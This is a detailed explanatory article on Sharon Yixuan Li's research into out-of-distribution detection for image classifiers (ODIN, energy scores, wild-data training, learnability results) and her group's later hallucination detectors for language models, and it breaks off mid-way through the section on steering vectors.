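# Sharon Yixuan Li on why deployed AI models must know what they don't know

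## Li's case that models must know what they don't know (to 2021)

A machine-learning model is trained on a limited set of examples, but in use it can receive inputs unlike any of them. A skin-disease classifier gets photographs of diseases it wasn't trained on, and a driving system films objects that never appeared in its training footage. Most models give an answer anyway. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to quantify how much such an answer can be trusted, so that a system can withhold the answer or pass the decision to a person when trust is too low.

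Sharon Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has worked on this problem since about 2016. She earned her PhD at Cornell in 2017 under John Hopcroft, was a research scientist at Facebook AI until 2019, spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford and joined Wisconsin in 2020, as she recounts in *UW-Madison Computer Sciences Department welcomes Sharon Li*. In 2024 she told L&S Magazine, a University of Wisconsin publication, that she wants a model to "abstain from making a prediction" when given something new, and called this the central theme of her research.

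Li usually describes the goal as models that "know what they don't know". Here, a model "knows" its limits if a number computed from it differs reliably between inputs it can handle and inputs it can't, and if the system around it acts on that number.

### The helicopter and the truck

Li's favourite illustration is a model that her group trained on BDD100K, a large collection of road footage. She described it in a 2022 talk, which the company Snorkel AI published as a transcript (Li, 2023, *Out of distribution blindness*). The model draws boxes around objects and sorts them into a fixed list of categories such as pedestrian, car and truck. When the group gave it a photograph of a helicopter from another collection, it labelled the helicopter a truck with high confidence.

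The system was working as designed. A classifier of this kind computes one raw number per category, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. If the raw numbers were 6 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for pedestrian, softmax would give "truck" a probability of about 0.98. Subtracting 5 from all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Weak evidence for every category can therefore look like strong evidence for a truck, and the classifier has no "none of these" option.

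The design rests on the closed-world assumption that data in deployment will come from the same distribution as the training data. This may not be true in an open world. In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the model trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that differ from them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) formally define the task of detecting OOD images in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Test images come from a mixture of *P*, the distribution behind the training set, and a different distribution, *Q*. The detector must decide whether each image came from *P*.

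But "differ" can mean more than one thing. A truck in heavy snow may differ from every truck in the training footage, yet "truck" is still the right answer, whereas no answer on the list is right for the helicopter. In the abstract of her October 2020 talk, *Reliable Open-World Learning Against Out-of-distribution Data*, Li (2020) wrote that an input unlike the training data "should not be predicted by the model". That holds for a new class of object, but it doesn't follow for a familiar object in new surroundings, where a refusal throws away a correct answer. Li's early experiments mostly concern new classes, so the inference is safe there, but in her writing for general readers she often refers to new "scenarios" as well.

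The overconfidence can be severe. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a paper with Li as last author, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a picture of a house number to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's softmax confidence was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 picture. They chose this pair of images to illustrate the problem, but their averages over whole datasets, discussed below, show the same pattern.

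Calibration does not necessarily fix this. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Engineers normally check this on held-out data similar to the training data. A driving model could pass that check perfectly and still be 98% confident about the helicopter, because the test data contained no helicopters. The organisers of ICML's 2019 workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, which Li co-founded, accordingly listed calibration and OOD detection as separate areas of work.

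Li's remedy is to let the system abstain. It computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. Otherwise it outputs the predicted class. In the driving example, the system would draw a box marked "unknown" around the helicopter. The car would still need to respond. Li's talk mentions warning the driver, which assumes there is a driver ready to take over.

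### Two ways to grade a detector

Suppose a team tests a detector on 1,000 familiar images, which should score higher, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The team sets the threshold so that 950 of the familiar images pass, then counts how many unfamiliar images also pass. If 357 do, the detector's FPR95, or false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is 35.7%. Lower is better. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as familiar, rather than a false alarm.

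The numbers are close to real ones. In an earlier talk, *Uncovering the unknowns of deep neural networks*, Li (2022) reported results for a CIFAR-10 network tested on images of house numbers. The obvious method, trusting the model's own softmax confidence, let through 48.87% of these images, which no person would mistake for an animal or a vehicle. The energy score, a detection score her group had proposed in 2020, let through 35.67%.

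The second measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree, because a detector can rank images a little worse overall and still do better at the one threshold people care about. On the house-number test, Liu and colleagues report a much better FPR95 for the energy score than for softmax (35.59% against 48.49%), but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%).

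Neither measure accounts for how often unfamiliar images appear, which matters a great deal in deployment. Suppose only 10 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar. A detector with an FPR95 of 35.7% would catch about 6 of them, but it would also reject about 50 familiar images, because its threshold is set to reject 5% of them. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be false, and a driver or doctor would soon stop reading them.

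### The argument of the 2021 essay

Li (2021) presented this case to general readers in *Making AI safe and reliable*, an essay published in the Wisconsin State Journal on 17 October 2021. Li begins by explaining that most models are built on the assumption that future data will look like past data, but that in deployment they will inevitably encounter labels and situations missing from the training set.

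This first step is hard to dispute. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), an independent study from the same year, treats 26 skin conditions as known, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. Its validation set includes dozens more as outliers, some of them fairly common, such as impetigo and cellulitis. Training on the missing cases can reduce the unknowns but can't eliminate them. Liang and colleagues considered this approach in 2017 and concluded that it was intractable because the possible OOD examples are endless.

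Li next writes that current systems can be overly confident even about data that look nothing like their training data. Her examples are the helicopter and a cow, both of which the driving model misidentified. The experiments above support this claim.

Li also warns that these errors can cause harm. For example, a medical system trained on one set of diseases could encounter a different one, and the patient could get the wrong treatment. The essay contains no documented case of this. Her real-world incidents come from other sources and fit her argument less well. In the 2022 talk, Li cited a news report of a Tesla running into a private jet worth $3.5 million. A jet is an unusual thing for a car to encounter, but she gave no evidence that the car's software had confidently mistaken it for something else. The profile in L&S Magazine cites a driver who died when his car's autopilot failed to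 recognise a tractor-trailer crossing the road. Trucks are common on roads and so clearly in-distribution. If anything, that crash illustrates that models also fail on familiar objects, and an OOD detector isn't built to catch those failures.

Li concludes from these steps that AI systems must be aware of their own uncertainty and limitations and must communicate them, "so that we know when to trust these systems". An uncertainty score helps only if it reaches whoever makes the decision.

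The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the premises alone. A hospital could restrict a classifier to patients who already have one of the known diagnoses, or have a doctor check every output. Li doesn't discuss these options in the essay. Her case is strongest where neither works because nobody can restrict the inputs and there are too many outputs to check, as on open roads and large social platforms. Li says her time at Facebook, where she worked on models that served billions of users, reinforced her belief that the problem matters.

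In the essay, Li calls the problem "largely unexplored", which is too strong; "largely unsolved" would have been fair. A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had written of "a plethora of recent research" on OOD detection and cited a 2018 paper by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, *Do deep generative models know what they don't know?* Li also credits the Computing Research Association with identifying the problem as central to AI research over the next 5 to 20 years. She seems to mean *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which an arm of that association sponsored.

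In the essay, Li also describes what she calls her grand vision, to move deep learning from the closed world to the open one. The vision has three parts: a system should be aware of its uncertainty, have "a mandate to confront unknown situations with caution", and improve by learning from the unknowns it encounters. For the driving model, this means scoring the helicopter as unfamiliar, declining to call it a truck, and eventually acquiring a helicopter category. Most of the work up to 2021 concerned the first part and used a simple threshold for the second. The third is a different sort of problem because someone has to identify the unknown objects, and each new category changes what counts as familiar.

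### Where this sat in a wider agenda

Li taught OOD detection alongside other subjects. In autumn 2020 she launched a graduate course on deep learning with seven topics, including "trustworthy deep learning". The slides for the first lecture (Li, 2020, *CS839 Special Topics in Deep Learning*) introduce this topic with a food classifier that receives a picture of something outside its training data. The schedule on the University of Wisconsin-Madison course site divides the topic's readings into three groups.

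The first is out-of-distribution reliability, with seven papers. The second is adversarial robustness, the study of inputs deliberately altered, often invisibly, to make a model fail. The third is fairness and group robustness. A model can score well on average but badly on one group of people or images, typically because it relies on a pattern that holds for the majority, such as a background that usually appears with a certain kind of bird.

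All three problems belong together because they concern models that do well on a standard test and fail outside it. But abstention doesn't suit them equally well. If a diagnostic model works poorly for one group of patients, declining to answer for that group avoids some errors but leaves the unfairness in place. The problems also interact. Li pointed out in her earlier talk that when a model has learned to associate bird species with backgrounds, an unfamiliar object in front of a familiar background becomes especially hard to detect.

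The course covered learning from the unknown separately, under lifelong learning. When Li taught the course again at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in autumn 2021, the schedule had the same three groups, with two papers on open-world recognition added to the lifelong-learning sessions. In these papers, a system flags unknown objects and later learns them as new classes.

Li makes the same argument in a more surprising place, the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The institute describes the researchers in its *AI Existential Safety Community* as keen to keep AI safe even if it surpasses humans at essentially all tasks. Li's profile there, *Sharon Li*, is undated but shares whole phrases with the 2021 essay. She explains why she cares about AI existential safety by citing the closed-world assumption, unseen categories, overconfident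 networks and the medical system that encounters an unknown disease. She then lists her research interests as OOD uncertainty estimation, uncertainty-aware learning in healthcare and computer vision, and open-world deep learning.

Her answer never mentions AI that surpasses people, systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, loss of human control, or deliberate misuse. She uses the word "catastrophic" about a classifier that puts an unfamiliar input into a familiar class. Li doesn't connect this problem to the institute's concern in the profile, although a very capable system would also meet situations its training didn't cover, and recognising them would be useful. A few paragraphs on a community page are thin evidence of anyone's full views, but they show that around this time she understood safety as reliability in deployment, even when answering a broader question.

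### "Why should we care?"

In the 2022 talk, Li recalled submitting one of her group's first papers on OOD detection, the 2017 study that introduced a detector called ODIN, and being troubled by people who asked, "Why should we care, and why bother solving this problem?" Six years later, she said, the first thing a reviewer would write about such a paper was that it tackled a very important problem. A reporter for L&S Magazine similarly wrote that many researchers were then trying to add a few tenths of a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, and that some openly wondered whether Li's problem was worth solving.

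Both versions rely on Li's memory, and the early indifference can't have been total. Liang and colleagues built on an existing baseline detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, and they cited a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on why classifiers should be aware of uncertainty when shown new kinds of inputs. Their ODIN paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018.

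By the time generative AI reached the public, the phrase "know what they don't know" had spread well beyond Li's field. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, built a 2024 brief around systems that can do this and used the phrase as a plain-language name for uncertainty quantification, which means estimating the probability that a model's output is wrong. That is a broader goal than spotting unfamiliar inputs, because a model can also be wrong about familiar ones. The brief opens with a conversation in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon.

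## Teaching image classifiers to reject unfamiliar inputs (2017 to 2023)

The simplest way to make a classifier abstain is to reject any input whose largest softmax probability is low. In her 2022 talks, Li showed that these scores overlap heavily for familiar and unfamiliar images. Many of both score close to 1, so no threshold separates them well.

Li explained the overlap with a toy problem in which a network learns to separate three clusters of points on a plane, one cluster per class. Training optimizes the network only to put each point on the right side of a boundary. The network divides the whole plane among the three classes, including regions that contained no training data. A point far from every cluster but well inside one class's region gets a confident label.

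### ODIN: stretching the gap between scores

ODIN, the 2017 detector, changes how a trained network is used without changing the network itself. First, it divides every raw output by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. For example, suppose two images each have three possible classes, and the top raw output leads the other two by 20 for one image and by 10 for the other. At *T* = 1, the softmax confidences are 0.999999996 and 0.9999. At *T* = 10, they are 0.79 and 0.58, which a threshold can easily separate. A high temperature helps because familiar images tend to have the bigger lead. Liang and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

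The second step, input preprocessing, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. Confidence usually rises more for familiar images, because their scores are more sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

For a DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-10, the two steps together cut the FPR95 on cropped pictures from another collection, TinyImageNet, from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet network, they cut it only from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, which a deployed system wouldn't have, though they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

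ODIN barely helped when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and tested it on the other 20. ODIN lowered the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### The energy score

Temperature scaling still depends only on the gaps between raw outputs. The energy score also uses their overall level:

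E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

Here fₖ(x) is the raw output for class *k*, and the sum runs over all the classes. Liu and colleagues found that a high temperature *T* made this score worse, so they set *T* to 1. Familiar images should have low energy. Researchers usually flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar image.

Suppose a classifier produces raw outputs of (12, 2, 2) for one image and (7, −3, −3) for another. In both cases, the largest output exceeds the others by 10, so softmax gives a confidence of about 0.9999. But the negative energies are about 12 and 7, so a threshold of 9.5 would accept the first image and reject the second. The example in the previous section was similar, with a negative energy of 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture.

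At *T* = 1, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest raw output. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher largest output. These differences cancel in the sum, so softmax loses information that helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In the example, −12 + 12 and −7 + 7 both come to about zero.

Li also links energy to likelihood. The probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), equals p(x, y) divided by p(x), where p(x) describes how likely the image itself is. Softmax is also a fraction, the exponential of one raw output divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the raw outputs. If the numerator corresponds to p(x, y), the denominator corresponds to p(x), and negative energy is log p(x) plus a constant.

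Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy tracks likelihood, however. The standard loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 5 to every raw output for one image leaves the loss unchanged but raises the negative energy by 5. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar images anyway, and they describe the scores as "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs. Their proof assumes this correspondence, so how well it holds in a real network has to be measured.

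Li's figures for CIFAR-10 against house numbers match the 2020 paper to within half a percentage point. The paper's other results are weaker. The table below gives FPR95 in per cent, and its last column is for networks that had extra training, which the next part describes.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Energy after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, Li's talk | 48.87 | 35.67 | about 1 |
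| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, Liu and colleagues | 48.49 | 35.59 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six collections | 51.04 | 33.01 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 84.59 | 85.82 | 28.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six collections | 80.41 | 73.60 | 47.55 |

With 100 classes instead of 10, energy did slightly worse than softmax on house numbers, and on average it let through nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance, an older method that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, let through an average of 54.04% on the same tests, but it needs more tuning.

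### Why Li wants to change the training

ODIN and the basic energy score are both post-hoc methods, meaning that engineers add them to a finished classifier. Li values this because the classifier's accuracy stays the same and the extra safety layer requires almost no additional resources. But she told her 2022 audience that she doesn't think anyone can fundamentally solve the problem "without rethinking how machine learning models are trained". A post-hoc score relies on boundaries that the network learned for another purpose, and it can't change them, even if they assign a huge empty region to "truck".

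Her alternative is a training loss with two parts:

total loss = classification loss + λ · energy loss

The classification loss is the usual one. The energy loss opens a gap between familiar images and example outliers by penalising familiar images with energy above one limit, m_in, and outliers with energy below another, m_out. The weight λ, 0.1 in the paper, sets how much the energy loss counts. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set m_in to −23 and m_out to −5. The penalty is the square of the distance past the limit, so a familiar image with an energy of −20 incurs a penalty of 3² = 9, and an outlier with an energy of −9 incurs a penalty of 4² = 16. Images on the correct side of their limit incur none.

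The extra training took about six minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The error rate went from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

Most of the improvement came from showing the network outliers, judging by Liu and colleagues' comparison of energy training with an earlier method, outlier exposure. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its softmax probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Li co-wrote. Without outliers, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 51.04% for the softmax score and 33.01% for the energy score. With the same outliers, it was 8.53% for outlier exposure and 3.32% for energy training.

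The source of these outliers is therefore important. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a vast collection scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. None of the outliers needed a label. But such a broad collection probably contains many pictures similar to those in the tests, and a hospital has no comparable set of images of unknown diseases.

### Learning from wild data

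Li's answer is to collect the outliers after deployment. A working classifier receives a steady stream of unlabelled inputs, most of them familiar and some not. She calls this wild data and models it as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

P_in is the distribution of familiar inputs, P_out is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and π is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. Nobody knows which inputs are familiar, so a team can't simply treat them all as outliers.

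Katz-Samuels and colleagues get around this in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) with a method called WOODS. It trains the detector to reject as much wild data as possible while wrongly rejecting only a small share of the labelled familiar data and keeping the classifier accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 wild images, 100 of them unfamiliar (π = 0.1), and the limit on wrong rejections is 5%. The detector can reject only about 45 of the 900 familiar images, so to reject many more images than that, it has to find the unfamiliar ones.

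At π = 0.1, WOODS outperformed the best earlier methods when the unfamiliar test images came from the same distribution as those in the wild data. This is a favourable test because the detector had already trained on the kind of unfamiliar image it had to detect. A deployed system would encounter its first helicopters before it could train on images of them.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors on images of plant diseases, calls the WOODS assumption the most realistic of those it tested. But its researchers built the "wild" data themselves by mixing held-out plant images with pictures from a standard set of outliers. Li's group later adapted the mixture idea from WOODS to language models.

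### More classes and misleading backgrounds

Li wrote in a blog post that most existing detection methods had been developed around small datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR-10, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Detection gets worse quickly as the number of classes grows, which she attributes to more complicated boundaries between classes.

In *MOS* (2021), Huang and Li measured the decline by training classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and testing them on iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals. As the number of classes grew, the FPR95 of the softmax baseline rose from 21.02% to 63.36%. Their method, which sorts the classes into groups and gives each group an "others" option, degraded by only 4.76%.

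The other difficulty Li raises is how to define "out-of-distribution" when a classifier has learned to associate bird species with their backgrounds. She says a definition has to separate the features that determine an object's class from those of its surroundings. The scores above do not distinguish between the two.

Real photographs also contain several objects. To mark only the helicopter in a street scene as unknown, a detector needs a separate score for each object.

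### When detection is provably impossible

Better methods can't remove every limit on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Sharon Li and colleagues asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to succeed. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Detection counts as "learnable" over a set of situations if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in all of them as its training data grows. A situation pairs a distribution of familiar inputs with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. If the set includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable.

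It also fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, provided that the available detectors include one that handles familiar inputs perfectly and one that handles unfamiliar inputs perfectly. For example, a skin photograph could equally show a known disease or an unknown one. Accepting the photograph is the better bet if unknown diseases are rare, and rejecting it is better if they are common. The training photographs show only known diseases, so a detector can't learn from them how common unknown diseases are.

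*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, so not knowing that share is only part of the problem.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an unfamiliar class could occupy them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is unlearnable when three conditions hold: the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), its members can accept infinitely many inputs, and for every input, some member would reject it. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

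The positive results need stronger assumptions. A large enough neural network can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they don't overlap with familiar ones and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for CIFAR-sized pictures it has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee has little practical value.

A more useful result concerns unfamiliar inputs that always lie at least some fixed distance from the familiar ones, such as handwritten digits when the familiar images are the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Detection is then learnable with a suitable family of detectors, if the inputs occupy a bounded region and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues leave open the theory of closely related classes, and they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

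Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach less negative results with a weaker standard of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from one situation to another. Detection meets this standard if a fixed distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two don't overlap and either the familiar or the unfamiliar distributions are sufficiently smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has such properties. They also strengthen one negative result by showing that a lack of overlap alone isn't enough even by this weaker standard.

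### Are the scores measuring the wrong thing?

The theorems concern what can be learned from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the use of the classifier itself. They argue that softmax and energy scores reflect how unsure a model is about which known label fits, which is a separate question from whether the input came from a different distribution. (Yucen Lily Li, of New York University, is a different researcher from Sharon Li.)

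Their example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which has learned only the features that distinguish one from the other. If an aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish a cat, the network will confidently classify it as a cat. The energy score has the same problem because it uses the same raw outputs. It measures the amount of evidence for the known classes, which may be high for the aeroplane.

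The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a model is unsure which label to give them even though they are familiar. When Yucen Lily Li and colleagues tested how well scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Conversely, a set of striped textures that no ImageNet class covers got scores just like those of familiar images. Scores of this type, including energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 models.

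Sharon Li conceded much of this in 2022, when she said that a classifier trained only on familiar data draws the wrong boundaries for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training with outliers pushes the network to learn what separates aeroplanes from both cats and dogs, and the drop from 33.01% to 3.32% shows how much that can help.

Training on outliers helps less when they don't resemble the ones the model meets in use. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Wild data narrows the mismatch by drawing the outliers from deployment, but it can't supply examples of something that hasn't appeared yet. The critics point out that in driving, the unfamiliar objects are different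 each time.

Their other objection is that such training can make a network less accurate. In their test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. Teaching a network to be unsure about strange-looking images can also make it unsure about a truck in the snow. They tested outlier exposure rather than energy training, which may reduce accuracy by a different amount. The accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report come from ordinary test images, so they don't show how energy training affects accuracy under changed conditions.

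The scores can still be useful despite this critique, because a measure of one thing can be a good indicator of another, as a thermometer reading is for infection. But they need to be tested on the kinds of unfamiliar input that matter, since a low FPR95 on images of house numbers is little evidence that a score will also detect hamsters.

### One part of reliability

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. By 2023, Sharon Li was already teaching detection alongside methods for coping. That year she gave one session of *The Many Faces of Reliability of Deep Learning for Real-World Deployment*, a half-day tutorial at ICCV, a major computer vision conference held in Paris. The other sessions covered uncertainty estimation with groups of models, calibration, adapting to new conditions, and monitoring performance after deployment.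 Endemann (2024) later included the recording of her session in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, part of Wisconsin's online teaching material.

The driving system needs a detector for the helicopter and adaptation for the truck in the snow. Calibration helps with a distant shape that might be a car or a truck. The organisers argued for teaching these together because separate research communities had studied each kind of failure alone, although the failures might be more alike than they seemed. Outlier exposure shows the risk of working on one kind of failure at a time, since a team that measured only detection would have missed the fall in accuracy.

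## From unfamiliar images to hallucinating language models (2023 to 2025)

On 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, Li took part in a University of Wisconsin livestream about AI. In a short interview beforehand, the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Deep Learning*, she said that AI models "don't necessarily know what they don't know" and that she hoped to develop a generic algorithm that people could plug into different uses. The interview page is undated, but a press release of 13 March 2023, the Wisconsin Foundation and Alumni Association's *UW Now livestream*, links to it. Although chatbots were in the headlines, the university's summary of her talk, UW–Madison CDIS's *CDIS experts separate AI facts from fiction for The UW Now series*, uses a driverless car as its example.

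That September, MIT Technology Review named her Innovator of the Year. Its profile covers cars that encounter unfamiliar objects and medical systems that might find a new disease. Li says such situations call for a "safety-aware machine learning model that's able to identify what it doesn't know". The profile doesn't mention language models.

### Honesty and secret training data

By spring 2024, Li was making the same case about chatbots. In her interview with L&S Magazine, she said a model that knows its limits can be "more conservative and honest in answering a question". She also said industry wasn't investing enough in exploring models' blind spots.

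The reporter adds that improvements from image classifiers can't simply be applied to language models, and that the training data are often proprietary. Li says this "makes research harder, determining what the model doesn't know". She says some hallucinations, which the magazine defines as factually incorrect output, may start with misinformation in data crawled from the internet. She wants companies to be more open about their training data and about how they check its accuracy.

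The article also reports that the "error detection rate" on a simple image task had fallen from 50% to less than 5%, without naming the measure or the benchmark. This is most likely the FPR95 on CIFAR-10, whose classes include the cat, dog and truck that the reporter mentions. Energy training with outliers cut the average FPR95 there from about 51% to 3%. If those are the figures, the progress is real but narrow, because models trained the same way on CIFAR-100 still missed nearly half of the unfamiliar images.

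### Why "unfamiliar" is hard to define for a language model

The helicopter was clearly unfamiliar because the driving model had a fixed list of categories and a known set of training footage. A language model has no such list, and its training data may include much of the public internet. Outsiders usually can't search that data to see whether a question resembles anything in it.

Openness would help with that and would help researchers trace false claims to their origin, but it wouldn't make familiarity a good guide to truth. One question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, asks who first started Tesla Motors. Many web pages about Tesla credit Elon Musk, who joined after two engineers had founded the company. A model that answers "Elon Musk" is repeating a familiar but false claim. Conversely, a model can correctly add two numbers that have never appeared together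 in its training data.

A hallucination detector therefore has to assess the question and answer together, whereas an OOD detector assesses the input. Jiawei Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) also draw parallels between the two problems in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, which treats hallucination detection as a statistical test.

### HaloScope: finding hallucinations without labels

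Li's group made the move in 2024 with a detector called HaloScope. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from the answers that a deployed chatbot produces every day. Nobody has checked these answers, so they are a mixture:

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) · P_true + π · P_hal

P_true is the distribution of question-and-answer pairs with truthful answers, P_hal is the distribution of pairs with hallucinated ones, and π is the hallucinated share. The formula has the same form as the one for wild data in the image work, with "truthful" in place of "familiar". But P_true isn't the distribution of the training data, which contain falsehoods too. Du and colleagues say the earlier work on unlabelled data addressed a different problem with a different approach.

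HaloScope then sorts the mixture in three steps.

First, it represents each question and answer as an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from one of the model's internal layers. It subtracts the average embedding and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

Second, it scores each answer by how far its embedding extends along those directions. With a single direction **v**, the score is the squared dot product of the centred embedding **f** and **v**:

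ζ = ⟨**f**, **v**⟩²

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and **v** were (0.6, 0.8). An answer at (4, 7) would score (2.4 + 5.6)² = 64, and one at (2, −1) would score (1.2 − 0.8)² = 0.16. With a threshold of 10, HaloScope would provisionally label the first answer hallucinated and the second truthful. The full version averages the scores over several directions and gives more weight to directions with more variation.

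Third, it trains a small neural network on these provisional labels. The network gives every new answer a truthfulness score between 0 and 1, and a system could withhold answers that score too low.

The second step assumes that hallucinated answers are a minority and lie farther from the centre than truthful ones. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and the direction of greatest variation could just as well separate answers about sport from answers about chemistry. Du and colleagues guard against that by using 100 question-and-answer pairs whose correctness they know to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The method therefore needs a few labels, although it doesn't train on them.

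They tested HaloScope on four sets of questions, including TriviaQA (trivia), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TyDiQA-GP (reading comprehension). The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for distinguishing the language model LLaMA-2-7b-chat's truthful answers from its hallucinated ones.

| Questions | HaloScope | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.64 | 67.95 |
| TriviaQA | 77.40 | 75.96 |
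| CoQA | 76.42 | 74.70 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 94.04 | 80.38 |

HaloScope's lead is large on two of the four sets and less than two points on the other two. A classifier trained with correct labels for all the answers reached 81.04% on TruthfulQA, only slightly better than HaloScope. But that test used only about 200 questions, too few to measure a two-point gap reliably.

HaloScope needs only one answer to each question, while several competing methods compare ten. It also did much better on TruthfulQA than two methods that prompt a model to state its confidence or check its own answer, which scored 53.04% and 51.81%, barely better than guessing. This fits Li's idea of a model that knows its limits, since numbers inside the model carried information about errors that its stated confidence didn't. In the group's later tests, however, self-checking reached 73.7% with a newer model, Qwen-2.5-7b.

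Du and colleagues also found the directions on TriviaQA and used them to score TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC was 76.26%, close to the original 78.64%. But they then trained the classifier on TruthfulQA answers, so the result doesn't show that a finished detector works on a new kind of question. They leave for future work the problem of test answers that differ from the unlabelled answers used to train the detector.

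### Steering the model to separate true from false

The group's next detector addressed HaloScope's reliance on embeddings that the language model had learned for another purpose. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* that training a model to predict the next word favours fluent text over accurate text, so truthful and hallucinated answers can be mixed together in its embeddings. Li had made a similar objection to image detectors that rely on boundaries learned for classification.

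Their solution is the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a single list of about 4,000 numbers. After the model has written an answer, the system feeds the question and answer back in and adds the vector to the numbers at an intermediate layer. After the later layers process the altered numbers, the final embeddings of truthful and hallucinated answers form two separate clusters. The system scores a new answer by which cluster centre its embedding is closer to. It removes the vector while the model is writing, so the model's ordinary answers don't change.

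Park and colleagues first train the vector on 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other datasets. They use it to assign provisional labels to unlabelled answers, keeping the proportions of truthful and hallucinated answers the same as in the labelled set. Then they add the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training data and train the vector again.

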